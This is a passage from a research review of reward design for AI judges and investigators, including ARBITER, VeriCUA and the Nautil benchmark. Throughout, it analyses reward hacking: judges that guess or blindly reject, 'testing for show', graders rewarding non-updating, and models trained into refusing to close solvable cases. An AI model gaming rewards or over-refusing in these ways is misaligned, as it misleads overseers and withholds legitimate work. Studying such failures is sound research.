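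The number of tool calls fell sharply under the answer reward and more gradually under the evidence reward. It also fell sharply for the judge that Deng and colleagues trained on verdicts alone.

The listed facts aren't as necessary as the method assumes. In a sample of training attempts, the typical correct attempt found only 42% of them, compared with 26% for the typical incorrect one. The model Qwen-Flash checks whether a page supports a fact, and it also grades the answers in both training and testing. If it wrongly accepts pages or answers, the reward and the reported accuracy could both rise. The researchers checked its decisions by hand on a sample of attempts, which reduces this risk.

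### From answering questions to judging

Most of this evidence comes from models answering questions. Even the legal models predict court decisions rather than grade another model's work. A judge rewarded for each step should also be able to raise its reward by padding its investigation, and rewarding only new evidence should help here too. Crediting individual steps should also help, because a judge's attempts likewise mix useful steps with useless ones.

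Useful steps are harder to identify when training a judge. EG-GRPO has a list of facts because the researchers started with the facts and wrote questions around them. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real piece of work. A trainer could plant known faults in good work, but the judge would practise only on faults the trainer thought of.

FactAgent's way of valuing facts would also be less reliable for a judge that only accepts or rejects. A model rarely guesses the right answer to an open question, but a judge can guess the right verdict half the time. If a useless fact appears in two attempts, there is then a one-in-four chance that both are right by luck, which would make the fact look valuable.

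*HiPRAG*'s definition of a needless search fits judges worst. If a judge already believes the bridge opened in 1932 and a search confirms it, Wu and colleagues would count the search as wasted. Yet the page it found may be the only evidence that someone else can check. A second independent source is also useful to a judge, although finding one earned no reward in the bridge example. A potential based on how well the evidence supports each fact could reward that confirmation, but the trainer would need a way to tell an independent source from a copy of the first.

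## Rewarding evidence that can be tested by running it

When a judge reviews a computer program, the trainer can ask the judge for a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and then run the program on it. The trainer doesn't have to decide which of the judge's searches or tests were useful. Deng and colleagues built the reward for their judge, ARBITER, around counterexamples.

### How ARBITER judges a program

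ARBITER is a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. It gets a problem statement and a program, and it can write and run its own tests in an isolated environment, with up to 30 tool calls. It can't see the official tests or a correct solution.

At the end, ARBITER submits a verdict, a diagnosis and a generator. The verdict is either "accepted" or a type of failure, such as a wrong answer or running out of time. The diagnosis explains the fault in words. The generator is a short Python program that prints an input meant to break the program under review. ARBITER submits a generator instead of the input itself because some faults appear only on very large inputs, which a few lines of code can produce.

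An outside system runs the generator, checks that the input it produces obeys the problem's rules, and gives that input to both the program and a correct solution. The counterexample succeeds if the input is legal and the program crashes, exceeds its limits or prints a wrong answer. This result is never shown to ARBITER and affects only its reward.

One problem in the test set is to output an array of numbers that meets certain minimums and maximums, or −1 if no such array exists. A program that had passed all the official tests used 0 internally to mean "no minimum given", although 0 is also a legal minimum. ARBITER found this conflict and submitted a tiny input that required a single number with a minimum of 0. The program printed −1, but an array containing just 0 would have been correct.

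### What happened when only the verdict counted

The training set had 20,000 programs, 85% of them faulty. In a diagnostic run, Deng and colleagues rewarded only the verdict. The training reward rose, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The share of attempts in which the judge used no tools rose from 45% to above 70%.

The judge probably learned to guess. Rejecting every program is right 85% of the time on this training set, so testing increases the reward only if it makes the judge right more than 85% of the time. The untrained model was far less accurate than that on the harder test programs, even with tools. The researchers say the results are consistent with guessing, but they don't report how often the judge rejected programs. They also don't report a verdict-only run with equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, which might have kept the judge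 testing.

Other models have kept using tools when training rewarded only their answers. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) describes a model that could zoom in on parts of an image. Rewarded only for correct answers, the model kept making useful calls and made fewer harmful ones. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised tool use on Countdown from less than one call per attempt to about one. Countdown is a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, and guessing rarely works. The code-running judge that Xu, Chen and colleagues trained also learned to use its tool from a reward built around the verdict. The collapse in ARBITER's diagnostic run is therefore best read as a warning about verdict rewards when one verdict is usually right.

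### Making the reward depend on a breaking input

For the full training, Deng and colleagues divided the reward for a faulty program into five parts.

| What the judge does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejects the program | 0.05 |
| Submits a generator that runs | 0.05 |
| Produces a legal input | 0.10 |
| Breaks the program with that input | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

The small early rewards give the judge something to learn from before it first breaks a program. Accepting a correct program earns 1. If the judge breaks a program that passed the official tests, it earns an extra 0.10, so it gains more from proving the tests wrong than from accepting their result.

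The next table compares average rewards for four simple strategies on the training set. The last strategy is hypothetical and assumes that the judge names the failure correctly whenever it breaks a program.

| Strategy | Verdict reward | ARBITER's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everything, with no input | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Accept everything | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Reject everything, with a legal but harmless input | 0.85 | 0.17 |
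| Test everything, break 60% of the faulty programs, accept the rest | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The verdict reward favours blind rejection over honest testing, because the honest tester accepts faulty programs it fails to break. ARBITER's reward favours honest testing instead. The strategy in the third row comes closest to testing for show, and it earns only slightly more than accepting everything.

Deng and colleagues also left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, so small rewards produce small advantages. With the division, a single harmless legal input among 15 bare rejections would get as large an advantage as a single input that broke the program.

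A fake counterexample is easier to catch than a fake explanation because running it shows that the program still works, so it earns little reward. ARBITER can still make things up in its diagnosis, but that won't make a harmless input break the program.

Partial rewards can make a judge too eager to find fault. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to refute false mathematical claims. They made each claim by removing a condition from a true theorem. A Python program checked whether the model's example met the remaining conditions and made the conclusion fail. One version of the reward gave up to 0.35 for an example that met the conditions without refuting the claim, but −0.20 for declining to give an example. Another gave zero in both cases.

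The two versions refuted about the same share of false claims, 49% and 46%. But when the researchers gave the models true theorems in the format used in training, the model trained with partial credit recognised only 33% of them as true, while the model trained without it recognised 66%. When they asked directly whether each theorem was true, the difference was small and inconsistent. All the claims in training were false, so neither model was rewarded for recognising a true one. ARBITER's training set included correct programs and gave full reward for accepting them, which should reduce the risk of the judge rejecting correct programs.

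### What the training achieved

Across two collections of faulty programs, ARBITER could break 40.6% before training and 62.7% afterwards. On the set of 900 correct and faulty programs, its verdicts were right 71.4% of the time before training and 87.4% afterwards. The initial 71.4% was poor, because rejecting all 900 programs would have been right 66.7% of the time.

This table follows the faulty programs from the harder contest problems. Each percentage except the last is a share of the cases that passed the previous stage.

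| Stage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a generator | 70% | 92% |
| The generator ran | 97% | 99.8% |
| The input was legal | 92% | 99% |
| The input broke the program | 73% | 87% |
| Faulty programs broken overall | 46% | 79% |

The improvement came both from attacking more of the faulty programs and from attacking them more successfully. ARBITER also used slightly more turns per program than the untrained model, so this reward did not reduce testing the way the verdict reward did.

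OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found counterexamples for 81.5% of the faulty programs across both collections by reading alone, though its output cost about 65 times as much. A counterexample is equally good evidence whether the judge found it by running tests or by thinking. Rewarding counterexamples therefore makes rejections easier to trust, but it doesn't guarantee that a strong judge will investigate visibly.

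The reward doesn't keep investigations short, either. As training continued, ARBITER's responses grew so long that 27% of attempts ran out of time. The researchers then began subtracting 0.6 from a successful attempt's reward if it was among the longest for its program and at least a quarter of the attempts at that program had done equally well. When they kept this penalty on throughout training, the judge eventually took 7 turns instead of 10, but it broke 59.1% of the faulty validation programs instead of 62.3%. They therefore switched the penalty on and off during training.

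### The diagnosis that nobody scores

The reward never depends on whether the diagnosis is correct, so a judge that breaks a program and then explains the fault wrongly can still earn the full reward. A diagnosis longer than 1,000 tokens is penalized by 0.05.

Deng and colleagues had three competitive programmers check 400 of the diagnoses, and they found 332 correct, 65 incorrect and 3 too vague to be useful. Of the 163 correct diagnoses that described a bug, 134 pointed to specific code and 88 also described the fix. The researchers didn't check the untrained model's diagnoses in the same way, so it isn't clear whether training improved the diagnoses.

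Among diagnoses that came with a counterexample, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct ones and 10.3% of the incorrect ones. The researchers take this as support for using counterexamples as a stand-in for diagnosis quality. But part of the gap comes from how the programmers labelled the cases. If ARBITER reported a bug in a program that had passed the official tests, they marked the diagnosis incorrect unless a working counterexample supported it. This rule accounts for 37 of the 65 incorrect diagnoses.

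The unscored diagnosis was also the most useful part of ARBITER's feedback for fixing programs. When two models used the feedback to revise their own programs, adding the diagnosis to the verdict gave better results than adding the generator in 10 of 12 comparisons, and adding both was no more reliable than adding the diagnosis alone. With ARBITER's feedback, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an expected score of 385 on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, above the gold-medal threshold of 361. With feedback from the official judging system and the same submission limit, its expected score was 335, although the two methods used different amounts of computing.

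### Why accepting a program is still a guess

A single valid input that breaks a program proves the program is faulty, but testing can prove it correct only by covering every possible input. If a fault appears on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it.

Some faults almost never appear on random inputs. One of the contest problems involves up to 200,000 cows playing a version of rock, paper, scissors. ARBITER tried 2,000 random cases on one program and found no wrong answers. It then identified a loop whose running time grew with the square of the number of cows using the same strategy. Giving all 200,000 cows the same strategy made the program take 40 billion steps, which put it far over the time limit. The official tests had also missed this fault.

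ARBITER can test a program just as thoroughly when it accepts it. In one case, it compared a program with a slow but simple solution on 100,000 random tests, worked out the largest number of steps the program could need, timed it on a large input and checked the boundary cases. It correctly accepted the program and received a reward of 1, but it would have received the same reward for accepting the program without running anything. The reward therefore requires evidence for most rejections but only the right verdict for acceptances.

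This also affects what a judge should do when it suspects a fault but can't find a breaking input. Let p be its estimate of the probability that the program is faulty. If it rejects the program with a harmless legal input, its expected reward is 0.20p, assuming that wrongly rejecting a correct program earns nothing. If it accepts, its expected reward is 1 − p. Accepting is better when

1 − p > 0.20p, or p < 0.83

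So the judge can earn more by accepting a program that it thinks is probably wrong. A trainer can discourage this by subtracting a penalty for wrong acceptances. With a penalty of 0.5, accepting earns more only when 1 − 1.5p > 0.20p, which lowers the threshold to about 0.59.

Deng and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in whether they used this penalty. On the harder problems, the penalty raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 77.8% to 81.0%, but lowered the share of correct programs that the judge accepted from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left it out of the final version because rejecting a correct program is also harmful when the judge is choosing among several.

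Even without the penalty, the final judge was not especially lenient. On the harder problems, it accepted only 67% of the correct programs, and 83% of the programs it accepted were correct. This may be because 85% of the programs in its training set were faulty.

Accepting only when several separate checks pass, as Kong and colleagues did with proofs, makes acceptances more reliable, but it doesn't produce evidence that anyone else can verify.

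Official labels have the same weakness, because "correct" usually means only that a program passed a fixed set of tests. In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that the best models, given enough attempts, found errors in over 5% of the full-score submissions they examined, across about 30 problems. A verdict reward would penalise a judge for rejecting these programs. ARBITER's reward can correct the label only when the judge finds the fault.

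### Where else this kind of evidence exists

Checking ARBITER's counterexamples required a program to decide which inputs were legal and a correct solution for comparison. Experienced programmers wrote the legality checks for its 39 test problems, plus special output checks for six problems with more than one right answer. Much ordinary software has neither a complete specification nor a correct version to compare with.

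In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their model two programs for the same problem. The model earned a reward of 1 for a legal input on which the programs' outputs differed, 0 if the outputs matched and −1 for an illegal input. Computing this reward doesn't require a correct solution, but a disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. To choose among many programs, the researchers ran them all on the generated inputs and favoured those that agreed with the largest group. This can fail when most of the programs share a mistake.

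In code review, a failing test can provide similar evidence. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, requires one for every fault the auditor reports. A finding without a failing test becomes an informational note and can't be rated high severity. This keeps unproven suspicions visible, whereas ARBITER's reward gives them almost no credit.

Showing that someone has fixed a fault is harder. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and a programmer makes it reject negative numbers. A test with −3 now passes, but the function still accepts zero. In tests on artificial revision histories, a method that used three sampled checks per complaint wrongly reported a fault as fixed in 11% of the cases where it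 remained. A later change can also bring back a fault that was properly fixed, so each test result applies only to the version of the code on which it ran.

Reviewers can test some scientific claims by running the researchers' code. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) works through an imaginary paper about computer networks. The imaginary paper's scripts support a claim about shorter delays, but only on synthetic data. It has no code to test its claim that the method works on real 5G networks, so the review marks that claim "unsupported", which does not mean false. A judge rewarded only for runnable evidence might learn to ignore such claims.

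Formal logic can provide evidence for either verdict. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given a set of premises. The model can support "true" with a proof of the statement and "false" with a proof of its negation, and Lean checks both. The asymmetry disappears for these two answers but remains for "unknown", which has no proof to check.

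The benefit for accuracy was small. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 92.7% when training rewarded its answers and format, and 93.7% when training also rewarded the separate lines of reasoning, including their proofs. Random rewards gave 91.9%, compared with 90.0% before training, so much of the improvement didn't depend on what the reward measured. Lean checks only a formal translation of each problem, and models wrote those translations. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof proves nothing about the original question.

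In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) went further and checked every step. For each step, a logic program checks whether the facts the step cites could all be true while its conclusion is false. If they can't, the conclusion follows. The reward is 1 for a step that follows, names the right rule of logic and makes progress, 0.3 for a step that only follows, and 0.1 for a step that is in the right format but doesn't follow. Only the steps that the final answer depends on share the credit for a right answer, which limits the reward for adding valid but irrelevant steps.

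Rewarding checked steps raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 3.2 points and the share of its steps that passed the strictest check by 10.8 points, compared with the best of the other methods tested, which included rewarding only answers. A newer Qwen model already answered nearly all the questions correctly. Its accuracy hardly changed, but the share of its steps that passed rose by 5.1 points. It may therefore be worth rewarding checked steps to get a proof that others can verify, even when the answers don't improve.

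Running code can only partly test most writing and advice. For example, it can show that an advertisement is too long, but not that it is dull.

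## Teaching a judge what to check and when to stop

A judge that can't settle a case with one failing input has to decide where to look and when it has seen enough. Two experiments from October 2026 trained models to do this mainly by rewarding their final decisions. In one, the judge learned to look in more useful places, while in the other, the investigator was right more often but seemed to rely less on the evidence.

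### A judge that sends out a probe

In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to decide whether a computer-use agent finished its task. These agents are models that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Screenshots may not show whether the agent finished, so the judge can have the computer inspected in the state the agent left it.

The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then writes three to five conditions that finished work must meet. It marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The verdict is success if every condition is satisfied and failure if any is violated. Otherwise, the judge sends the unresolved conditions to the probe, a second model that clicks through the live computer and returns screenshots and a status for each condition. The judge can call the probe up to twice, for up to 15 steps each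 time. Training changes only the judge, so any improvement in where the probe looks comes from the conditions the judge writes.

A well-written condition saves a lot of searching. One task was to turn off the Presenter Console, a feature of a presentation program. When the condition required only that the feature be off, the probe took nine steps and never found the setting. The trained judge's condition also included the setting's location, under Tools and then Options, and the probe needed two steps. Another task required notes on every slide. GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison and reached no verdict, while the trained judge directed the probe to look for a single slide without notes, which was enough to prove failure.

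### The price of a probe

The reward depends on whether the judge used the probe at all and whether its verdict matches that of the task's official checker, a program that inspects the result.

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the judge has probability p of being right from the screenshots and probability q of being right after probing. Deciding immediately earns 1.7p − 0.7 on average, and probing earns q − 0.3 if it always ends in a verdict. Probing therefore pays when

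q > 1.7p − 0.4

A judge that is right 70% of the time from screenshots gains from probing only if that raises its accuracy above 79%. At 80%, it would have to reach 96%. Above about 82%, probing can't increase its reward even if it always leads to the right verdict. Below 57%, a judge is close to guessing and can gain from probing even if it learns nothing, because a wrong verdict is penalized less afterwards. But the reward is the same for one call as for two, so it doesn't encourage unnecessary extra calls the way step bonuses do.

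An unresolved verdict carries a larger penalty than a wrong one, so the judge should guess if its two calls don't settle the question. This makes sense for a judge that must supply a reward for every attempt, but it discourages the judge from reporting that the evidence is insufficient.

GRPO requires several attempts at the same case, which the judge can't make because replaying the agent's actions may not reproduce the same state, and the probe's clicks can change it. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated advantages much as GRPO does, but across a batch of different cases.

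With only one attempt per case, there is no way to tell whether the judge could have reached the same verdict without the probe. This is partly why training penalizes probing. Comparing each attempt with the batch mean is also noisier than GRPO's comparison, since an attempt can score above the mean just because its case was easy.

### What the judge learned

The judge first learned to imitate about 1,270 verifications in which the model Kimi K2.6 had reached the right verdict. It then trained with the reward on 280 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The table shows how often verdicts matched those of the official checkers on OSWorld and on two benchmarks not used in training.

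| Judge | Desktop | Phone | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters, prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| The same, after imitation | 79.4% | – | – |
| The same, after imitation and reinforcement learning | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |

More than two-thirds of the desktop gain came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added 2.6 points, mainly on verdicts that used the probe. This gain is less certain than the reported interval for the final score (80.1% to 83.8%) suggests, because the interval treats four verdicts on each of 414 runs as independent. The trained judge was barely ahead of GPT-5.4 on desktop tasks, but it is much smaller and probed less than half as much. Training added little on the web tasks.

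*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a judge that always checks the final state first, then the history, and inspects the live environment only if neither settles the case. Run on the same untrained Qwen model, this judge agreed with the desktop checker 65.3% of the time, below the 73.7% for the prompted judge and probe.

When Wang and colleagues took away the trained judge's probe, its agreement with the checker on desktop tasks fell from 82.0% to 74.1%. Some of this drop is probably automatic, because a judge that can't look further may answer "uncertain", which never matches the checker's verdict.

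They also examined 33 desktop cases where the screenshots left out the deciding evidence but the probe could still reach it.

| Probe's actions | Prompted GPT-5.4 | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at relevant evidence | 47.6% | 61.9% |
| Aimless scrolling and waiting | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| Returned to the same target | 19.8% | 13.6% |
| Led nowhere | 25.4% | 21.7% |

Training didn't reward the judge for writing relevant conditions, so a reward for the verdict and the use of the probe can accompany a better investigation. However, the comparison is with a different model, not with the same judge before training, and it doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of imitating Kimi K2.6.

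The trained judge was somewhat useful for training agents. In Wang and colleagues' test on 280 tasks, the share that an agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1% when the trained judge supplied the reward and to 45.7% when the untrained one did. On 74 unfamiliar tasks that involved several applications, the agent solved 13 before training, 17 with the trained judge and 15 with the untrained one, so the differences were only a few tasks.

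While training the agent, the trained judge used its probe in only 4.3% of runs, compared with 5.7% for the untrained judge. It matched the checker more often (81.4% against 77.8%) and failed a smaller share of successful runs (4.6% against 10.0%). Those wrongly failed runs and the 0.4% of verdicts that stayed unresolved account for at most 5 of its 18.6 points of disagreement with the checker, so it must have accepted work that the checker rejected in at least 13% of runs. The same calculation gives at least 10% for the untrained judge, so training may not have reduced this kind of mistake, which an agent can learn to exploit. The penalty for probing may contribute, since a judge that is confident in the screenshots has no reason to look further.

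### Deciding whether the evidence is enough

In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) trained models to investigate accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. Like AI judges, these models have to decide whether the evidence supports a verdict, though they don't grade another model's work. Their dataset, Nautil, has 731 cases, 412 of them from official investigations.

The model gets a question about the cause, a short brief, a few opening records and an index of everything else in the file. Each turn, it writes its current hypotheses and can request up to 12 items. Within 15 turns, it must either close the case and cite evidence for a cause, or leave it open and say what is missing. In the official cases, the right decision depends on whether the report determined the cause.

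A judge that is good at finding causes can still close cases it should leave open. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right cause in 84% of the 64 official test cases, but it closed 17 of the 41 that should have stayed open. In one, a small aircraft failed to climb and hit trees. A compression test after the accident found a weak cylinder, but nobody oversaw the test, and the maintenance records were missing. The official finding was a partial loss of power for undetermined reasons. Gemini wrote that it couldn't determine the reason, but it still closed the case.

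Bi and colleagues measure decisions by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of closable cases the model closes and the share of undetermined cases it leaves open. A model that always closes cases scores 50%, and so does one that never closes them. But the investigating agency is a strong clue to whether a case can be closed. US aviation and vehicle-defect cases mostly stay open, while most cases from transport and chemical-safety boards have a known cause. A rule based only on a case's source scores 83.0%.

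### Removing the grounds of a conclusion

To find out whether a model relies on the evidence, Bi and colleagues take a case that should close and delete the items that support its conclusion. They define these grounds as the items that GPT-6 Sol, the model that wrote their training examples, cited in its own answer. A matched control deletes the same number of other items. The source, the question and the size of the file are then the same in both versions, so they can't explain a difference in how often the model closes the case:

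change = share closed without the grounds − share closed in the control

The more negative the change, the more the decision depends on the evidence.

One case concerned side air bags that could fail because of faulty connectors. The file included 5,235 warranty claims, the manufacturer's campaign to repair defective connectors, and crash tests with the side air bags disabled. When the researchers removed two unrelated items, a model trained on the example investigations closed the case. When they removed the repair campaign and the crash tests, the trained model left the case open and treated the warranty claims as a sign of a possible fault. The untrained model closed the case on the warranty claims alone.

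The deleted items leave no placeholder in the index. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) warns that placeholders and unrelated passages can teach a model to recognise missing evidence by its format. A harder test leaves relevant but incomplete evidence, such as the warranty claims.

### Four ways to train the same investigator

Bi and colleagues first trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 545 investigations by GPT-6 Sol, which was given the official findings before writing them. They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning in three separate runs. The simplest reward gives +1 for the right decision to close or leave open and −1 for the wrong one. It also subtracts points for faults such as citing unread items, and for every turn after the sixth.

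The other two rewards add marks from a checklist that a separate model, GPT-6 Luna, fills in. The checklist covers whether the answer names the right cause, overstates the evidence, supports its claims and considers other explanations. If the model being trained leaves the case open, the checklist also covers whether its answer correctly identifies what is missing. One run counted these marks every time, and the other only when the decision was right.

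| Training | Balanced accuracy | Closed in the control | Closed without the grounds | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 92.8% | 87.0% | −5.8 |
| Imitation alone | 69.2% | 52.2% | 26.1% | −26.1 |
| Then decision only | 83.3% | 76.8% | 60.9% | −15.9 |
| Then checklist always counted | 56.7% | 24.6% | 8.7% | −15.9 |
| Then checklist counted if the decision was right | 73.0% | 58.0% | 37.7% | −20.3 |

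The decision-only reward gave the most accurate decisions, but that model still closed 61% of cases after the grounds were removed, a drop of 15.9 points. The model from the run that always counted the checklist had the same drop, but it closed few cases to begin with, so removing the grounds eliminated about two-thirds of its closures, compared with a fifth for the decision-only model and half for imitation alone.

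The decision-only reward also shortened investigations from 5.5 turns to 4.6, and the share of answers that addressed the main competing explanation fell from 38% to 17%. The reward hardly changed overstatement. With GPT-6 Sol as grader, 97% of the untrained model's answers contained overstatement, compared with 35% after imitation and 38% after the decision-only reward. The rates were much lower with Claude Sonnet 5 as grader, but they also fell greatly after imitation.

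Much of the evidence dependence seems to have come from the examples, in which the investigator keeps a ledger that marks each hypothesis as open, favoured or weakened and cites evidence for each change. Without the ledger in the examples, the drop after removing the grounds shrank from 26.1 to 8.7 points, although balanced accuracy rose to 76.3%. Asking an untrained model to keep such a ledger didn't help much, and the model still overstated the evidence in 95% of its answers.

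Bi and colleagues had also tried to reward the investigation itself. Their first design gave credit for covering the evidence and for updating hypotheses well. They stopped training with it after 17 steps because accuracy on validation cases hadn't changed and the model grading the updates was rewarding the investigator for *not* updating its hypotheses.

### How the checklist taught the model never to close

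After just ten training steps in which the checklist always counted, the model closed only 17.4% of the cases it should have closed. It had learned to write careful answers that left solvable cases open, but it had the best checklist score of the four trained models in the table and the lowest rate of overstatement, at 19%.

Let c be the checklist's mark for the conclusion and g its mark for identifying the missing evidence, both from 0 to 1. Let D be +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. Leaving aside the deductions for format, the rewards are

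closed: D + 2c − 1

left open: D + c + g − 1

A wrong decision gets a reward of at most 0 and a right one at least 0, so the checklist never makes a wrong decision score higher than a right one. But when every attempt is wrong, GRPO can still reinforce one of them. Suppose two attempts both leave a solvable case open, and one scores 0.8 on each part of the checklist while the other scores 0.2. Their rewards are −0.4 and −1.6, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. With the decision-only reward, both would get −1 and the model would learn nothing from them.

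Bi and colleagues suggest that ranking wrong answers in this way made the model less likely to close cases. The starting model failed to close 55% of solvable cases but wrongly closed very few undetermined ones, so groups in which every attempt was wrong would have consisted mostly of refusals. When training favors one refusal over another, the effect on the words "case not closed" may roughly cancel, because both attempts contain them. But training also reinforces the features that distinguish the better answer, such as hedging and listing gaps, and these usually lead to leaving a case open.

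When the checklist counts only after a right decision, wrong answers no longer earn different rewards. The same gate helped when the reward was for matching human reasons, and here too it prevented the collapse. But it raised balanced accuracy by only 3.8 points, compared with 14.1 for the decision-only reward.

GRPO can magnify the problem. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) analyses a reward that gives 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If two of eight attempts abstain and the other six are wrong, the abstentions get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58, whether λ is 0.1 or 10. As with small step bonuses, GRPO's rescaling cancels the size of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, a model should answer whenever it has more than a 9% chance of being right. In practice, training with this rescaling pushed abstention on answerable questions to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps.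 Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation preserved the effect of the penalty's size.

A model that has learned to refuse may also struggle to recover. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, showed that if answering every question loses points on average, training can suppress answers even to questions the model would get right. Once the model refuses nearly everything, it rarely produces an answer to learn from. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model also weakens, and the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress. In one experiment, a small model stopped answering within ten steps, even though it could still solve the questions. Nautil's reward differs because it deducts a point for wrongly leaving a case open, but a shortage of closures to learn from would still slow any recovery.

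Che and colleagues recommend having the model always answer and report its confidence during training, then using a threshold to decide when it should abstain. A judge trained this way would always give a verdict, and its developer would decide which verdicts to treat as unresolved.

### How certain the loss of evidence dependence is

The main evidence-removal results come from only 23 cases. The 95% interval for the change is −43.5 to −8.7 points after imitation and −30.4 to −1.4 after the decision-only reward. The difference between the two models is 10.1 points, with an interval from −10.1 to +29.0, so it could be due to chance. The difference is in the same direction across all 62 cases that include server failures (7.5 points) and across 20 cases where the deleted evidence probably didn't appear elsewhere in the file (18.3 points). These sets overlap, so the results aren't independent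 confirmation.

Closing a case without the grounds may sometimes be justified, because the file can contain other sufficient evidence. GPT-6 Sol still closed 35% of the cases after the researchers removed the items it had cited.

The accuracy result has a different weakness, because Bi and colleagues chose among versions of the decision-only model using a set that included 22 of the 64 test cases. This overlap doesn't explain the gain, since balanced accuracy on the other 42 cases was 86.4%, compared with 68.6% after imitation. But those 42 cases are a poor test of whether a model read the evidence, because the rule based only on the source scores 98.3% on them. Accuracy measured within each source is more informative, and it rose from 60.4% to 74.1%.

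### Why the two experiments point in different directions

The results may not conflict. Wang and colleagues didn't remove individual pieces of evidence, so their judge could have the same weakness as the decision-only investigator. A direct test would be to change only one of the probe's screenshots and see whether the verdict changes accordingly.

The rewards also treat checking differently. In VeriCUA, the penalty for a wrong verdict is 0.4 smaller if the judge has probed, so an unsure judge has a reason to probe. Nautil's decision-only reward gives no credit for reading and penalizes long investigations, so reading raises the reward only when it improves enough decisions. Deng and colleagues' judge was in the same position when it nearly stopped running code. But Wang and colleagues didn't compare their reward with a plain verdict reward, so we don't know whether the smaller penalty made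 the difference.

Nautil and VeriCUA also differ in how they reward a model for stopping without an answer. Nautil rewards leaving a case open when that is right, while VeriCUA gives an unresolved verdict the lowest reward. When Yang and colleagues trained a search agent with a reward that treated abstentions and wrong answers alike, it learned to guess. On questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted, its abstention rate fell from 47% before training to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps. VeriCUA's reward encourages guessing more strongly, although only after the judge has had a chance to probe.

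Guessing the decision from a case's source is an obvious shortcut in Nautil, but Bi and colleagues largely removed it from the reinforcement learning. They drew cases equally from every combination of source and correct decision, so guessing by source earned nothing on average. In an earlier run that counted the checklist and weighted the sources differently, the decisions drifted towards the usual decision for each source. Equal sampling repeats the same cases many times when a combination is rare. The training set had at most five vehicle-defect cases that should close, and the model would have seen each about 16 times by step 30, often enough to memorise some of them.

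Poor labels may explain part of the lost evidence dependence. A quarter of the cases drawn in training were server failures, which have no official report. GPT-6 Sol labelled them with the help of a diagnostic report. When it reinvestigated the 39 test cases it had labelled as closable, under the same conditions as the other models, it closed only five. If the training labels are similar, the reward often taught the model to close cases that GPT-6 Sol would have left open. Bi and colleagues started a run that left out server cases and included files with the evidence removed, which might have helped with both problems, but they stopped it at step 28 and give no results.

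VeriCUA's labels come from programs that inspect the computer, so they are more repeatable. For their tests, Wang and colleagues kept only runs that gave the same outcome in six replays. But a program can make the same error every time. Epoch AI found that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have errors serious enough to make them invalid. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has a separate category for runs that complete the task but fail the checker. Some of the runs that VeriCUA accepted but the checker rejected may therefore have been successful.

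### Rewarding the decision to stop

In a simulated task, the trainer can calculate whether the evidence is sufficient and directly reward the decision to stop. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks such as finding an object under one of four cups. After the agent has lifted two cups without finding the object, lifting one of the remaining two earns 0, while naming a cup earns about −7.4, even if the guess is right.

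On three benchmarks, training raised the share of attempts in which the agent answered with sufficient evidence from 8% to 51%, from 0.4% to 12%, and from 36% to 74%. Its accuracy improved because it waited longer before answering. Its steps were about as informative as before, and it was no more accurate than the untrained agent at the same level of evidence. Sin and colleagues therefore taught it when to stop but not what to check. Their method requires a simulator that can list every possible answer and rule out those the evidence excludes, which isn't possible for an essay or a crash report.

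Yang and colleagues separated finding evidence from deciding whether to answer or abstain. Their agent gets a bonus for finding the original source of a fact and the pages that lead to it. The bonus is the same whichever the agent then chooses, so it can't bias that decision. The bonus made little difference to agents that had learned from a strong model's searches. For agents that had learned from their own searches, it reduced how often eight copies of a false claim overturned a right answer, from 56.0% to 51.5%.

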